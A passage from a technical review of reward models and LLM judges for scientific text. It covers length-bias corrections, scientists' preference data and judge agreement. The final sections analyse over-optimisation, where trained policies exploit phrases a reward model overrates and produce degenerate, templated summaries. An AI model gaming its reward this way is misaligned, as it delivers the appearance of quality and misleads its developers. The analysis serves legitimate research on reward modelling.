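Zhao and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign of less length bias and more reliable votes. They may be right, but the coefficient can't distinguish bias from a reasonable preference, because the statistical model gives each language model a single strength and doesn't measure the quality of individual answers. If a language model's longer answers also explain the cited papers better, γ will include the effect of those explanations on the votes. A coefficient of zero wouldn't prove that the votes were unbiased either, because voters might be overlooking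 useful detail.

Other evidence from SciArena suggests that the researchers who voted cared about what the extra words contained. The team reviewed 200 votes involving o3, the OpenAI model ranked first on the site, and found that its strengths included more detail about the cited papers and broader coverage. Lack of detail was one of five common faults in 100 weak answers. The number of citations had little effect, with a coefficient of 0.039, compared with 0.209 in Search Arena.

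The right amount of detail also depended on the task. The team asked four researchers to compare SciArena with commercial tools that write much longer reports. For exploratory questions, the researchers sometimes found more useful information in the long reports. But one complained that such tools explained too much when they needed only two or three key papers.

To detect length bias in a reward model, a developer needs both the experts' choices and the model's predictions for the same pairs of summaries. For example, when two summaries differ by about 50 tokens, geneticists might choose the longer one 55% of the time, while the reward model gives it an average probability of 70%. The difference of 15 percentage points is a fair measure of bias at that gap, because the geneticists could also see any useful content in the longer summaries. Using probabilities also avoids exaggerating small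 preferences, which would happen if the developer counted only the model's top choices and the model always favoured the summary that most experts prefer.

### Corrections during training

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token from the score. In the example above, subtracting 0.02 per token would completely remove the reward model's error, but only because that error grows linearly with length at a known rate.

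Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, try to learn the shape of the effect from the reward model itself. Their method, FiMi-RM, works as follows:

1. They train an ordinary reward model on human comparisons and leave its length bias in place.
2. They train a small second network that sees only the length of each response, so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. Its output then traces how the scores vary with length, including any bends in the curve.
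3. They train the reward model further with two goals, which are to predict the human choices and to keep its scores uncorrelated with the small network's output.
4. During this last stage, they switch between the two networks every eight training steps, so that the small network keeps tracking whatever length effect remains.

Reward models built on two language models were trained on 30,000 comparisons of chat responses and tested on another 5,000. People had preferred the longer response in 58% of the test comparisons. The table gives the reward models' accuracy.

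| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the ordinary Gemma model did slightly worse than guessing when people preferred the shorter response. Reporting accuracy separately for cases where people preferred the shorter response and cases where they preferred the longer one takes no extra effort and would reveal many cases of length bias.

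The lower accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer response is harder to interpret. The researchers plausibly argue that the reward model no longer uses length as a shortcut, but accuracy would also fall if the correction removed a real preference for detail. They acknowledge that people may really prefer longer texts in some tasks, including summarisation. For scientific summaries, forcing the correlation between reward and length to zero could therefore make the reward model agree less with experts' preferences.

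In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from the causal question of what score a response would have received if only its length had been different. The ideal training data would include the same response at several lengths, but such pairs are very hard to create because cutting a response from, say, 100 tokens to 50 nearly always changes what it tells the reader.

They settle for a weaker requirement, which is that scores should be distributed in the same way at every length. They sort the responses into bins by length and compare the distributions of scores in each pair of bins. Their measure of the difference, called maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when two distributions are identical. The training loss becomes

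loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (sum of the differences between bins)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This would suit the faulty reward model in the worked example, but it would also punish an accurate one if good summaries really tend to be longer. A second version of the method handles this better by applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. Preferred responses can then score higher and also be longer on average, as long as a long preferred response doesn't tend to score higher than a short preferred one.

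The researchers checked the penalty's effect by having their reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt. Stronger penalties moved shorter responses towards the top. This confirms that the penalty reduces the influence of length, but it doesn't show that the shorter responses deserved their higher ranks. The researchers also report that language models trained against these reward models did better than ones trained with a simple length penalty.

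A small training set makes such corrections less reliable. With 300 comparisons, each of ten bins would hold 60 of the 600 summaries. The version that separates preferred from rejected summaries would have only about 30 in each group, so the penalty might reflect chance differences in quality.

### A correction without retraining

Developers often use a reward model that somebody else trained. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct such models as the models score new texts. They run the reward model on 500 examples and record each neuron's activation (the number it outputs) after the model has read the whole text. They then find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with length or with one of four other features, such as bold type and exclamation marks. When the model scores a new text,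 they replace those neurons' activations with their median values. This changes less than 2% of the neurons and is meant to give both texts in a pair the same length signal.

They compared this method with two simpler ones. One subtracts 0.001 per character from the score. The other, locally weighted regression, estimates the typical score for texts of similar length and subtracts it. The table shows results on RewardBench for FsfairX, a reward model with about 7 billion parameters.

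| Correction | Longer response is better | Shorter response is better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Penalty per character | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| Locally weighted regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| Changing neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

On this model, Shinoda and colleagues' neuron method barely changed accuracy on either group, though they emphasise that it avoids trading accuracy on one for accuracy on the other. The two simpler methods lost less than two points when the longer response was better and gained seven or eight when the shorter one was, a trade most developers would accept. The neuron method may still be useful when several features cause problems at once, since the simpler methods adjust only for length.

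### Newer reward models that favour short wrong answers

The makers of newer reward models selected training data to prevent length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that this can make the models favour shorter text instead.

The researchers used school mathematics problems because a solution can be made much longer and still reach the right answer. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They then asked the same model to make the correct solution wordier. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the correct ones 171 and the wordier versions 477. A reward model without length bias should choose the original correct solution and its wordier version over the incorrect solution equally often.

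All five reward models in the study failed this test. An older one, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct solution when it was wordy. It was evidently rewarding length. Several newer models, including some near the top of public rankings, more often chose a concise wrong solution over the correct one when the correct one was wordy. Part of this drop in accuracy might be justified if the rewriting introduced mistakes into the longer solutions.

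This error could be worse than the familiar one for scientific summaries. A reward model that penalises length could prefer a short summary of the cattle paper that wrongly reports a gene to a longer one that correctly reports a region. The developer might then mistake that choice for a preference for clear writing.

Fein and colleagues also tested a correction. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over the wordy correct solutions and over the concise ones, then subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling to length 1, the result is a direction p that represents wordiness. They removed the part of each text's representation that lies along this direction:

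h′ = h − (p · h) p

The final layer then computes the score from h′ instead of h. This reduced the bias in both the old and the new models, regardless of its direction. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method finds the direction without expert choices, so it could suit a project with few labels. A language model could write a concise and a wordy version of a few hundred genetics summaries, and geneticists would only have to check that the wordy versions added nothing useful or false. If the wordy versions added useful facts, the correction would remove the reward model's ability to recognise such facts.

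### Whether a correction holds at another length

The curve that the small FiMi-RM network learned is a reason for caution. The reward model's scores rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve was much flatter and in some cases fell slightly.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 per token to a summary's score up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A developer who has only short summaries measures this slope correctly and subtracts 0.02 per token at every length. Now consider a summary of 150 tokens and one of 250 tokens that deserves a score 1.0 higher. Without the correction, the model ranks them correctly because both receive the same length bonus. The correction subtracts 2.0 more from the longer summary, which biases the model against length. The longer summary now scores 1.0 lower than the shorter one, and the predicted probability that a person prefers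 it falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

A curved correction wouldn't solve this, because a developer with no summaries above 100 tokens has no data on where the curve bends. The bend at 100 tokens also came from reward models trained on one collection of chat responses, so the curve for another reward model could bend elsewhere or not at all.

Experiments with other corrections have also given mixed results. On RewardBench, locally weighted regression improved the accuracy of FsfairX by more than three points. Shinoda and colleagues also tried it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the responses. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% in the easy part, where the better response also has the more elaborate style, and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% in the hard part, where the better response is plainer. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

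Fein and colleagues' correction transferred better to new material. They computed the wordiness direction from mathematics solutions and removed it while scoring the varied responses in RewardBench 2. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the newer models, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected when a correction removes a penalty on long answers. This model could penalise wordy mathematics and still give higher scores to longer responses in general, because longer responses in a mixed benchmark often contain more useful material, while the wordy solutions had little to add.

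For open-ended requests, however, the researchers found that the choice of data mattered, so they computed a new direction from 293 prompts of the same kind as the test prompts. With the new direction, the average strength of the correlation between length and score among 64 responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For 190-word summaries, computing the direction from summaries of about that length would be safer than reusing one from single sentences.

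A developer could check any of these corrections with new comparisons at the target length, split by whether the experts preferred the longer or the shorter summary. With 50 pairs in each group, the difference in accuracy between the groups would have a standard error of about nine points, so the developer could notice the 33-point difference in the ordinary Gemma model but not a difference of ten points.

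### From short summaries to long ones

The most direct test would be to train a reward model on short summaries and evaluate it on long ones, keeping the field, judges and writing model the same. The closest experiments described so far all changed something besides length.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained reward models on news summaries about twice as long as those their Reddit-trained summarisers wrote. The larger reward model still agreed with labellers almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other. However, both summaries in each pair came from the same summariser, whose outputs averaged 300 characters with a standard deviation of 103. Two such summaries would differ by roughly 116 characters on average, or about 25 tokens. So although the summaries were longer, the typical gap between them was not much larger than the maximum of 24 tokens between Reddit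 users' summaries. In the worked example, a gap of that size does not change the ranking.

Le and colleagues tested a much larger change in length, as the preferred responses in HelpSteer3 are about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful. The Llama reward models lost about 12 points of accuracy whether they moved from short responses to long ones or from long to short. The annotators and topics also changed, so it is unknown how much of the loss was due to length.

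Even a reward model with no length bias could have trouble with long summaries. A 25-word summary may contain two claims, while a 190-word summary may contain fifteen, each of which the model would have to check against the paper. One wrong word is also a much smaller part of the longer text. The corrections for length bias change how length affects the score, but they don't help the model find errors.

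To distinguish length bias from a failure to detect errors, a geneticist could insert errors, such as "gene" for "region", into 25-word and 190-word summaries of the same papers. Each altered summary would be almost exactly as long as its original, so length bias couldn't affect the ranking. If the reward model scores the original higher 95% of the time for short summaries but only 70% of the time for long ones, it detects errors less reliably in long summaries.

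## Comparisons with the judgements of working scientists

Inserting errors into summaries can show whether a reward model detects "gene" in place of "region". Only scientists' own choices can show whether it would choose between two correct summaries as a geneticist does. Several teams have collected such choices, but on research ideas, literature reviews and answers to literature questions. These tasks differ from summarising one paper because the judge usually has no single source to check the text against.

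The simplest comparison uses SciArena-Eval, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from researchers' votes on the SciArena site. It measures how often an automatic judge picks the answer the researcher preferred. The best judge was o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, which was prompted to compare the two answers directly and agreed with the researchers 65.1% of the time. If SciArena's approximate ceiling of 82–90% also applies to the benchmark, o3's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing was less than half of the largest possible improvement.

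Nobody had trained o3 on researchers' votes, so its result doesn't show what a reward model could learn from them.

### Authors rating ideas based on their own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, did train reward models on scientists' judgements. (The paper has also appeared under the title *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*.) They collected the judgements as follows:

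1. They gathered 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Of these, 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry.
2. A language model extracted each paper's central question, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses.
3. Other language models, 26 in total, proposed new hypotheses from the question and background alone.
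4. The team emailed an author of each paper five of these proposals, chosen to be as different from each other as possible.
5. The author rated each proposal from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility of testing and probability of being true, then said how likely they would be to pursue it.

The paper's example question is why people who are jointly liable for a group's loans repay more reliably than individual borrowers. The paper's hypothesis is that group members monitor and pressure each other. A language model given only the question might propose the same explanation or a different one.

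The team invited 112,101 scientists. Only 6,749 (6%) took part, but they were similar to non-respondents in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI. They were also very well qualified, since they had just written papers on the topic. Of those who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

### How the ratings became training data

One scientist's 7 may mean the same as another's 5, so Bao and colleagues compared only ideas rated by the same person. From each scientist's ranking of five ideas, they kept the four adjacent pairs (first and second, second and third, and so on). The order within the other pairs follows from these. When the researchers included the other pairs too, the model reached about 90% accuracy on the training pairs but less than 60% on new ones.

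This procedure yields at most 19,880 pairs, which is the 25,139 sets of ratings minus one for each of the 5,259 scientists. The researchers held out 5,000 pairs for testing and dropped ties, so fewer than 15,000 remained for training. That is far fewer than in the Reddit study, but still not a small set. Neighbours in a ranking are the hardest pairs to predict, so accuracy on randomly chosen pairs would probably be higher.

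The training loss takes account of how strongly the scientist preferred one idea:

loss = −ln σ(r(A) − r(B) − λm)

Here σ is the logistic function, A is the idea with the higher rating, m is the gap between the two ratings and λ sets the weight of that gap in the loss. Suppose a biologist rated A at 7 and B at 4, and the model scores A 3 points higher. With λ = 0, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which is 0.05 here, so the pair has little further effect on training. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.69, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Strong preferences therefore affect the model more than weak ones, but the difference in scores no longer converts directly into the probability that a person prefers A.

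Bao and colleagues compared five language models as starting points and chose Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. The larger Qwen3-32B was no more accurate (60.4% against about 61%), whereas in the Reddit study each doubling of model size raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Noise in the scientists' ratings may limit accuracy in Bao's study more than the model's understanding of the ideas does.

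### Accuracy against off-the-shelf models

The table compares the trained reward models with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a leading off-the-shelf reward model, and with o4-mini Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering.

| Scorer | Test pairs | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | Biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | Social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
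| Skywork reward model | All fields | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini, rating each idea separately | All fields | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini, comparing the two ideas | All fields | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The Skywork model did little better than guessing, so training on people's preferences among general responses evidently didn't enable it to predict scientists' judgements of hypotheses. Such a model could fail in the same way on summaries of genetics papers.

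The low scores for o4-mini when it rated ideas separately are misleading because it often gave both ideas the same middling rating, and Bao and colleagues counted every such tie as a mistake. When it had to choose between the two ideas, it was only 8, 3 and 6 points behind the biology model. They distrust these direct comparisons because the LLM judges' answers changed with the order of the ideas and the wording of the question. This objection is fair, but a developer could average over both orders. The benefit of training on thousands of expert ratings is much smaller in the direct comparisons than the average of 14 points the paper reports. Since o4-mini dates from 2025, a newer judge might reduce the benefit further.

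### One field or all fields

Bao and colleagues also trained a general model on all fields and compared it with models each trained on one field. Each cell shows the general model's accuracy first, then the field-specific model's.

| Test field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.1% / 68.6% | 56.7% / 62.1% | 64.2% / 67.2% |
| Social science | 62.8% / 64.3% | 62.2% / 62.2% | 63.6% / 66.8% |
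| Medicine | 62.2% / 66.5% | 66.0% / 59.6% | 68.5% / 65.5% |
| Chemistry | 62.8% / 60.0% | 59.1% / 47.6% | 67.7% / 62.0% |

Chemistry is the closest case to that of a developer with little data. If chemists responded in proportion to their share of the preprints, they supplied about 600 pairs, including about 150 for testing. The chemistry model was worse than the general model on all three criteria and no better than guessing on feasibility. With so few test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the overall pattern is better supported than any single comparison.

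The general model's results on chemistry are indirect evidence of transfer between fields, because its training data included some chemists' ratings. Chemists probably supplied only a few per cent of the training pairs, so most of what the model learned about judging ideas must have come from biologists, medical researchers and social scientists. The researchers tested each field-specific model only on its own field, so their results don't show how a model trained on biologists' ratings alone would do on chemistry.

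They say that field-specific models do better in biology and social science because these fields have more data. This fits biology, but medicine accounts for 20% of the preprints and social science for only 9%, so the explanation works only if social scientists responded more than twice as often as medical researchers. The chemistry model's training accuracy appears as 56.12% for all three criteria, which looks like a copying error.

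Bao and colleagues also estimated how each rating affected a scientist's willingness to pursue an idea, which bears on whether fields have different standards. An extra point for probability raised willingness by 0.33 points in biology and medicine and by 0.27 in social science. Novelty and feasibility had smaller effects, with no clear difference between fields. Scientists thus combined the three criteria in similar ways, although biologists and sociologists may still mean different things by "novel".

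### Why 61% is a weak human benchmark

Bao and colleagues say that their reward models close the gap to the consistency of human reviewers, which they put at 61.0%. This figure comes from reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science, and not from the scientists who rated the ideas. To calculate it, Bao and colleagues took pairs of papers from the same conference and checked whether two sets of reviewers scored them in the same order.

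Different people usually reviewed the two papers, so a paper could come out ahead simply because its reviewer was generous. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each score is the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's harshness and random error, all independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Two sets of reviewers then agree about which paper is better with probability

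1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between the score gaps in the two sets. If different people review the two papers, ρ is 1/3 and agreement is 61%. If the same person reviews both, harshness cancels out, ρ rises to 1/2 and agreement to 67%.

The equal variances are only an assumption, but the scientists in the survey did rate all their ideas themselves. Against a benchmark of 67%, the biology model would be slightly ahead on novelty, level on probability and behind on feasibility. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is a minimum that any reliable model should exceed, so exceeding it isn't evidence that a reward model judges as well as a scientist.

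A better benchmark would be how often a scientist gives the same ranking again after a few weeks, because the reward model's input includes information about that scientist. On SciArena, researchers repeated their own votes 94% of the time. Ratings of hypotheses may be less stable, but the limit could still be well above 67%.

### Ideas that resemble the judge's own

The reward model receives the author's own hypotheses along with the research question, the background and the proposed idea. These hypotheses matter because authors judged ideas partly by how much they resembled their own. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, an increase of 0.1 was associated with ratings 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 points higher for feasibility and 0.32 points lower for novelty. Authors were also more willing to pursue similar ideas, even after the researchers controlled for these three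 ratings.

A reward model could therefore predict many ratings by measuring how close an idea is to the author's hypotheses, without assessing the science. This makes the accuracies harder to interpret, though it isn't necessarily a fault, since an author who has tested a similar idea may have good reason to think it probable. Bao and colleagues tried several simple novelty measures based on an idea's distance from the background, and these did about as well as guessing. Distance from the author's hypotheses would be a more useful baseline.

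A reward model for summaries could take a similar shortcut. If its input includes the abstract, it could favour summaries that resemble the abstract, and annotators in OpenAI's 2019 project readily took copying as a sign of accuracy. Unlike a summary, a proposed hypothesis makes no claim about what a paper found, so a reward model can predict scientists' opinions of ideas without learning to check a claim against a source.

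### Reward models for one researcher

Bao and colleagues pooled the ratings of thousands of people. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, instead trained a separate reward model for each judge, starting from a language model with 27 billion parameters. They collected five ideas for each of 400 real requests for research ideas, using five language models, each contributing 400 ideas. Two researchers with PhD-level experience rated all 2,000 ideas on a five-point scale. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) also rated them, and the paper calls all five judges "researchers".

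The researchers trained each reward model on ratings of 1,600 ideas from 320 requests, then tested it on pairs of ideas from the other 80 requests. Rating all 2,000 ideas at five minutes each would take one person about 167 hours, so a single dedicated geneticist could provide roughly this many ratings.

A reward model that reaches 77% accuracy on one person's ratings may have learned that person's taste, or it may have learned features almost everyone likes. To test this, Gu and colleagues also scored the same ideas with "off-target" reward models, trained on another judge's ratings. The two judges' reward models had the same starting point, training ideas and type of input, so any consistent difference between them must come from the ratings. The table gives the results for three of the five judges.

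| Ratings to predict | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| PhD 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% |
| Haiku | 71.7% | 60.0% | 82.7% | 90.7% | 91.7% |

Gu and colleagues emphasise that the matching reward model was the most accurate for every judge, but for the two people, the other person's reward model was nearly as good. It was 1.9 points less accurate on PhD 1's ratings and 5.3 points less on PhD 2's, keeping 93% and 82% of the matching model's advantage over guessing. The researchers report margins of error of about three points for two comparisons between language models. If the margins for the people are similar, the 1.9-point difference could be due to chance.

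This may help a developer who can afford only one geneticist, because a model trained on one person's choices may predict a colleague's almost as well. But the two researchers may have had unusually similar tastes. The raters in the team's pilot study were two doctoral students from its own lab. If the main study recruited in the same way, its raters would probably agree more than two geneticists from different institutions would.

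Ratings from language models were a much poorer substitute. The reward model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted 91.7% of Haiku's new ratings but did worse than guessing on PhD 2's. A developer who used Haiku to label both the training and test pairs would therefore see high accuracy without learning whether the model could predict the scientist's ratings. Part of this gap may come from the inputs, since only the models trained on language models' ratings also received a literature review.

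The accuracies of 77% and 80% are well above those of Bao and colleagues, with far fewer ratings. This may be because one person is more consistent than thousands, or because the language model was larger. The ideas may also have been easier to rank, because the five writers ranged from the small Qwen3-8B to the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. A reward model could rank many pairs correctly from the writers' styles alone. If both people preferred the stronger writers, reliance on style would also explain why each person's model worked so well for the other. This could be checked by measuring the accuracy of a scorer that always ranks the five writers in the same order.

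The 80 test requests were also the validation data. If the researchers used them to decide when to stop training, the matched models' accuracies will be slightly too high, and the gap between matched and off-target models will be slightly too wide.

### Language models that agree with each other

Haiku's and Gemini's judgements resembled each other more than either resembled the two people's. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in judgements of literature reviews. The study recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. They compared two anonymous drafts of a literature review at a time, some written by people and the others by nine AI systems. They voted separately on five criteria, choosing either draft, a tie or "both bad", and produced about 3,000 judgements on each criterion.

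The researchers then had Qwen3-235B, a large language model, judge 500 of the same comparisons without training on the experts' votes. They also measured how often it agreed with a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Criterion | Qwen judge with experts | Experts with each other | Qwen judge with DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
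| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

The two language models agreed about three quarters of the time on every criterion, but the Qwen judge agreed with the experts only 55–62% of the time. Agreement between two automatic judges is therefore no evidence that either is right. Both may favour fluent, well-formatted text, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues suggest. A developer who trusted labels only when several language models agreed on them could select for the models' shared errors.

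The evidence against the judge is weaker on the individual criteria. On support for claims, the Qwen judge agreed with the experts as often as they agreed with each other, and on research suggestions it agreed with them more often. Zhao, Chen and colleagues conclude that the experts' agreement shows a clear quality signal, but that holds only for coverage and overall usefulness. The sample also seems to have been tiny, since all the figures for agreement between experts are multiples of 1/36, which suggests about 36 comparisons and margins of error of 11 to 16 points. The judge's agreement figures aren't strictly comparable with the experts' either, because the judge received half credit whenever the expert had voted for a tie or "both bad".

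The Qwen judge failed most clearly on drafts written by people. The experts ranked these drafts first overall, and AI systems won only 208 of 904 decisive matches (23%) against them. The judge ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten.

This one error may account for much of the low agreement. About 30% of the experts' judgements were comparisons with human drafts. If the judge always chose the AI system's draft in such comparisons, it would have agreed with the experts on only 23% of them. If they also made up 30% of the 500 comparisons, the judge must have agreed with the experts on about 77% of the rest to reach 60.6% overall. A reward model that is reasonably good at comparing machine-written summaries could therefore fail badly when a person wrote one of the two.

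### Right rankings and wrong choices

Zhao, Chen and colleagues improved the judge by showing it examples of expert judgements on reviews with a similar structure or topic, along with research gaps taken from human drafts. They call the result LitJudge. Its ranking of the ten sources of drafts by overall usefulness had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the experts' ranking, up from 0.47. (This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.) The correlation started higher with newer judges and also rose, from 0.77 to 0.95 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.81 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

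These correlations are impressive, but they are for rankings of whole systems. A judge can rank systems well and still make many mistakes on individual pairs, as Hwang and colleagues found with the judge they tested.

Suppose geneticists prefer system X's summary to system Y's for 65% of papers, and a judge picks the geneticists' choice 65% of the time, whichever system it came from. The judge will then choose X's summary for

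0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545

or 54.5% of papers. With 100 papers, it will rank X above Y about 82% of the time. With 1,000 papers, it will almost always do so. The ranking becomes nearly certain to be right, but the judge is still wrong about 35% of the individual pairs.

The original Qwen judge is a real example of this. When the human drafts are left out, its published ratings rank the nine AI systems almost exactly as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.97. Yet by the rough estimate above, its choices differed from the experts' in nearly a quarter of the comparisons between those systems.

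Averaging removes only errors that don't favour one side. The judge consistently underrated human drafts, so more comparisons would only have made their low rank more certain. A single such error can also largely determine a correlation based on ten items. The published ratings, with the human drafts included, give a correlation of 0.64 (the paper reports 0.47, perhaps from a different sample). Moving only the human drafts, from eighth place to first in the judge's ranking, would raise it to 0.98. LitJudge's improvement could therefore come largely from learning that experts prefer human drafts. The researchers also drew the examples and the test comparisons from the same set of 500, which may have made this preference easier to learn.

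Rank correlations can also differ between fields for reasons unrelated to expertise. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built HypoArena, a benchmark in which language models propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence. Its 988 cases cover six areas, including biomedicine and finance. The researchers created them by removing the conclusions from finished documents, such as research papers and accident reports. A language model then compared the hypotheses from two systems, judging each pair twice with the order reversed. The researchers report that the resulting rankings align strongly with human experts' judgements.

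A judge can match such rankings more closely when the systems are further apart. In finance, the ratings of the top four systems span 108 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, the first would beat the fourth in about 65% of comparisons. In biomedicine, the top four span only 34 points, so the first would beat the fourth about 55% of the time. A judge that was wrong equally often on individual pairs in both fields would mix up the leading systems more often in biomedicine, and its rank correlation there would probably be lower.

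HypoArena also includes hypotheses that a language model extracted from the original expert documents. The judge ranked these second to fourth out of 16 in finance, IT operations and safety investigations, but sixth in biomedicine and machine learning and ninth in social science. The judge may undervalue scientists' hypotheses, as the Qwen judge undervalued human drafts. But the systems' hypotheses may have been better, or the extraction may have weakened the scientists' ideas. Only experts comparing the same pairs could distinguish these explanations.

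## What happens when a model is trained against the reward

In the tests so far, the reward model or judge scored texts that somebody had already chosen. Using the scores to select new texts, or to train the model that writes them (the policy), is a harder test. Both uses favour the texts with the highest scores, and a text can score highly just because the reward model overrates it.

Suppose one in 1,000 machine-written summaries of genetics papers contains a phrase that the reward model scores far too highly, such as a claim to have found "the gene for" something. A test on 500 pairs would include about one such summary, so the fault would change the measured accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points at most. But if a developer generates 1,000 summaries of the cattle paper and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and the developer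 will then keep a summary that does. Training the policy is worse, because the phrase becomes more common as training goes on.

Random errors in a reward model do less damage than systematic ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a simple case in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. On average, half of any increase in score is then a real improvement, and selecting for higher scores never makes the texts worse. The texts get worse only if the reward model has learned something that stops being true outside its training data, for example that longer answers are always better.

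### The penalty for departing from the starting model

To keep the policy close to familiar texts, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r is the score for summary y of source x, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model assign to that summary. The constant β sets how strong the penalty is. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the starting model to write a summary, and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 100 ≈ 0.23.

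The average of this logarithm over the policy's own summaries is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero at the start of training and grows as the policy changes. The final policy with 6.7 billion parameters had a β of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 14, so its average penalty was 0.7.

The penalty discourages the policy from writing the same kind of summary every time, and from writing summaries very different from those the reward model was trained on. It does not correct the reward model's mistakes. In the example above, if the policy changed so that every summary contained the one-in-1,000 phrase, the KL divergence would be ln 1,000, or 6.9. With β at 0.05, the penalty would be only 0.35, so the change would increase the penalised reward if the reward model overrated the phrase by more than that.

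### Light and heavy optimisation on Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier reward model, using different values of β. The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and had been trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the Reddit users' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation, people's preference for them fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. This over-optimisation occurred even though the reward model had far more training comparisons than a small project would have.

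The researchers published summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. The summaries followed much the same template whatever the post was about, with phrases such as "stubbornly postponees" and "pls halp", though they still conveyed the rough gist. Any reader can see that something has gone wrong in these summaries, but some would miss the error if a policy learned to call every region of a chromosome a gene.

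Even on pairs of summaries written by the final policy, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers less often (62.3%) than on pairs from a model of the same size that had only been trained to imitate Reddit users (69.7%). Labellers also agreed with each other less often on the final policy's pairs (60.4% against 70.8%), so the summaries in each pair may simply have been closer in quality.

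Best-of-N sampling is a gentler way to use a reward model. The policy writes N summaries and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. The researchers used this method, with N up to 2,048, to compare their reward models with ROUGE, which measures word overlap. As N grew, the quality of the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. ROUGE did worse even though it had access to the human-written summary of each post.

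For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or only 3.2 for N = 64. Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from the starting model than best-of-N did to reach the same average score, but labellers found the two methods' summaries about equally good. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

### How size and data affect over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. Its choices served as the training labels for smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised texts against each small model and checked whether the gold score also rose. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed the formula

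gain = d(a − bd), where d = √KL

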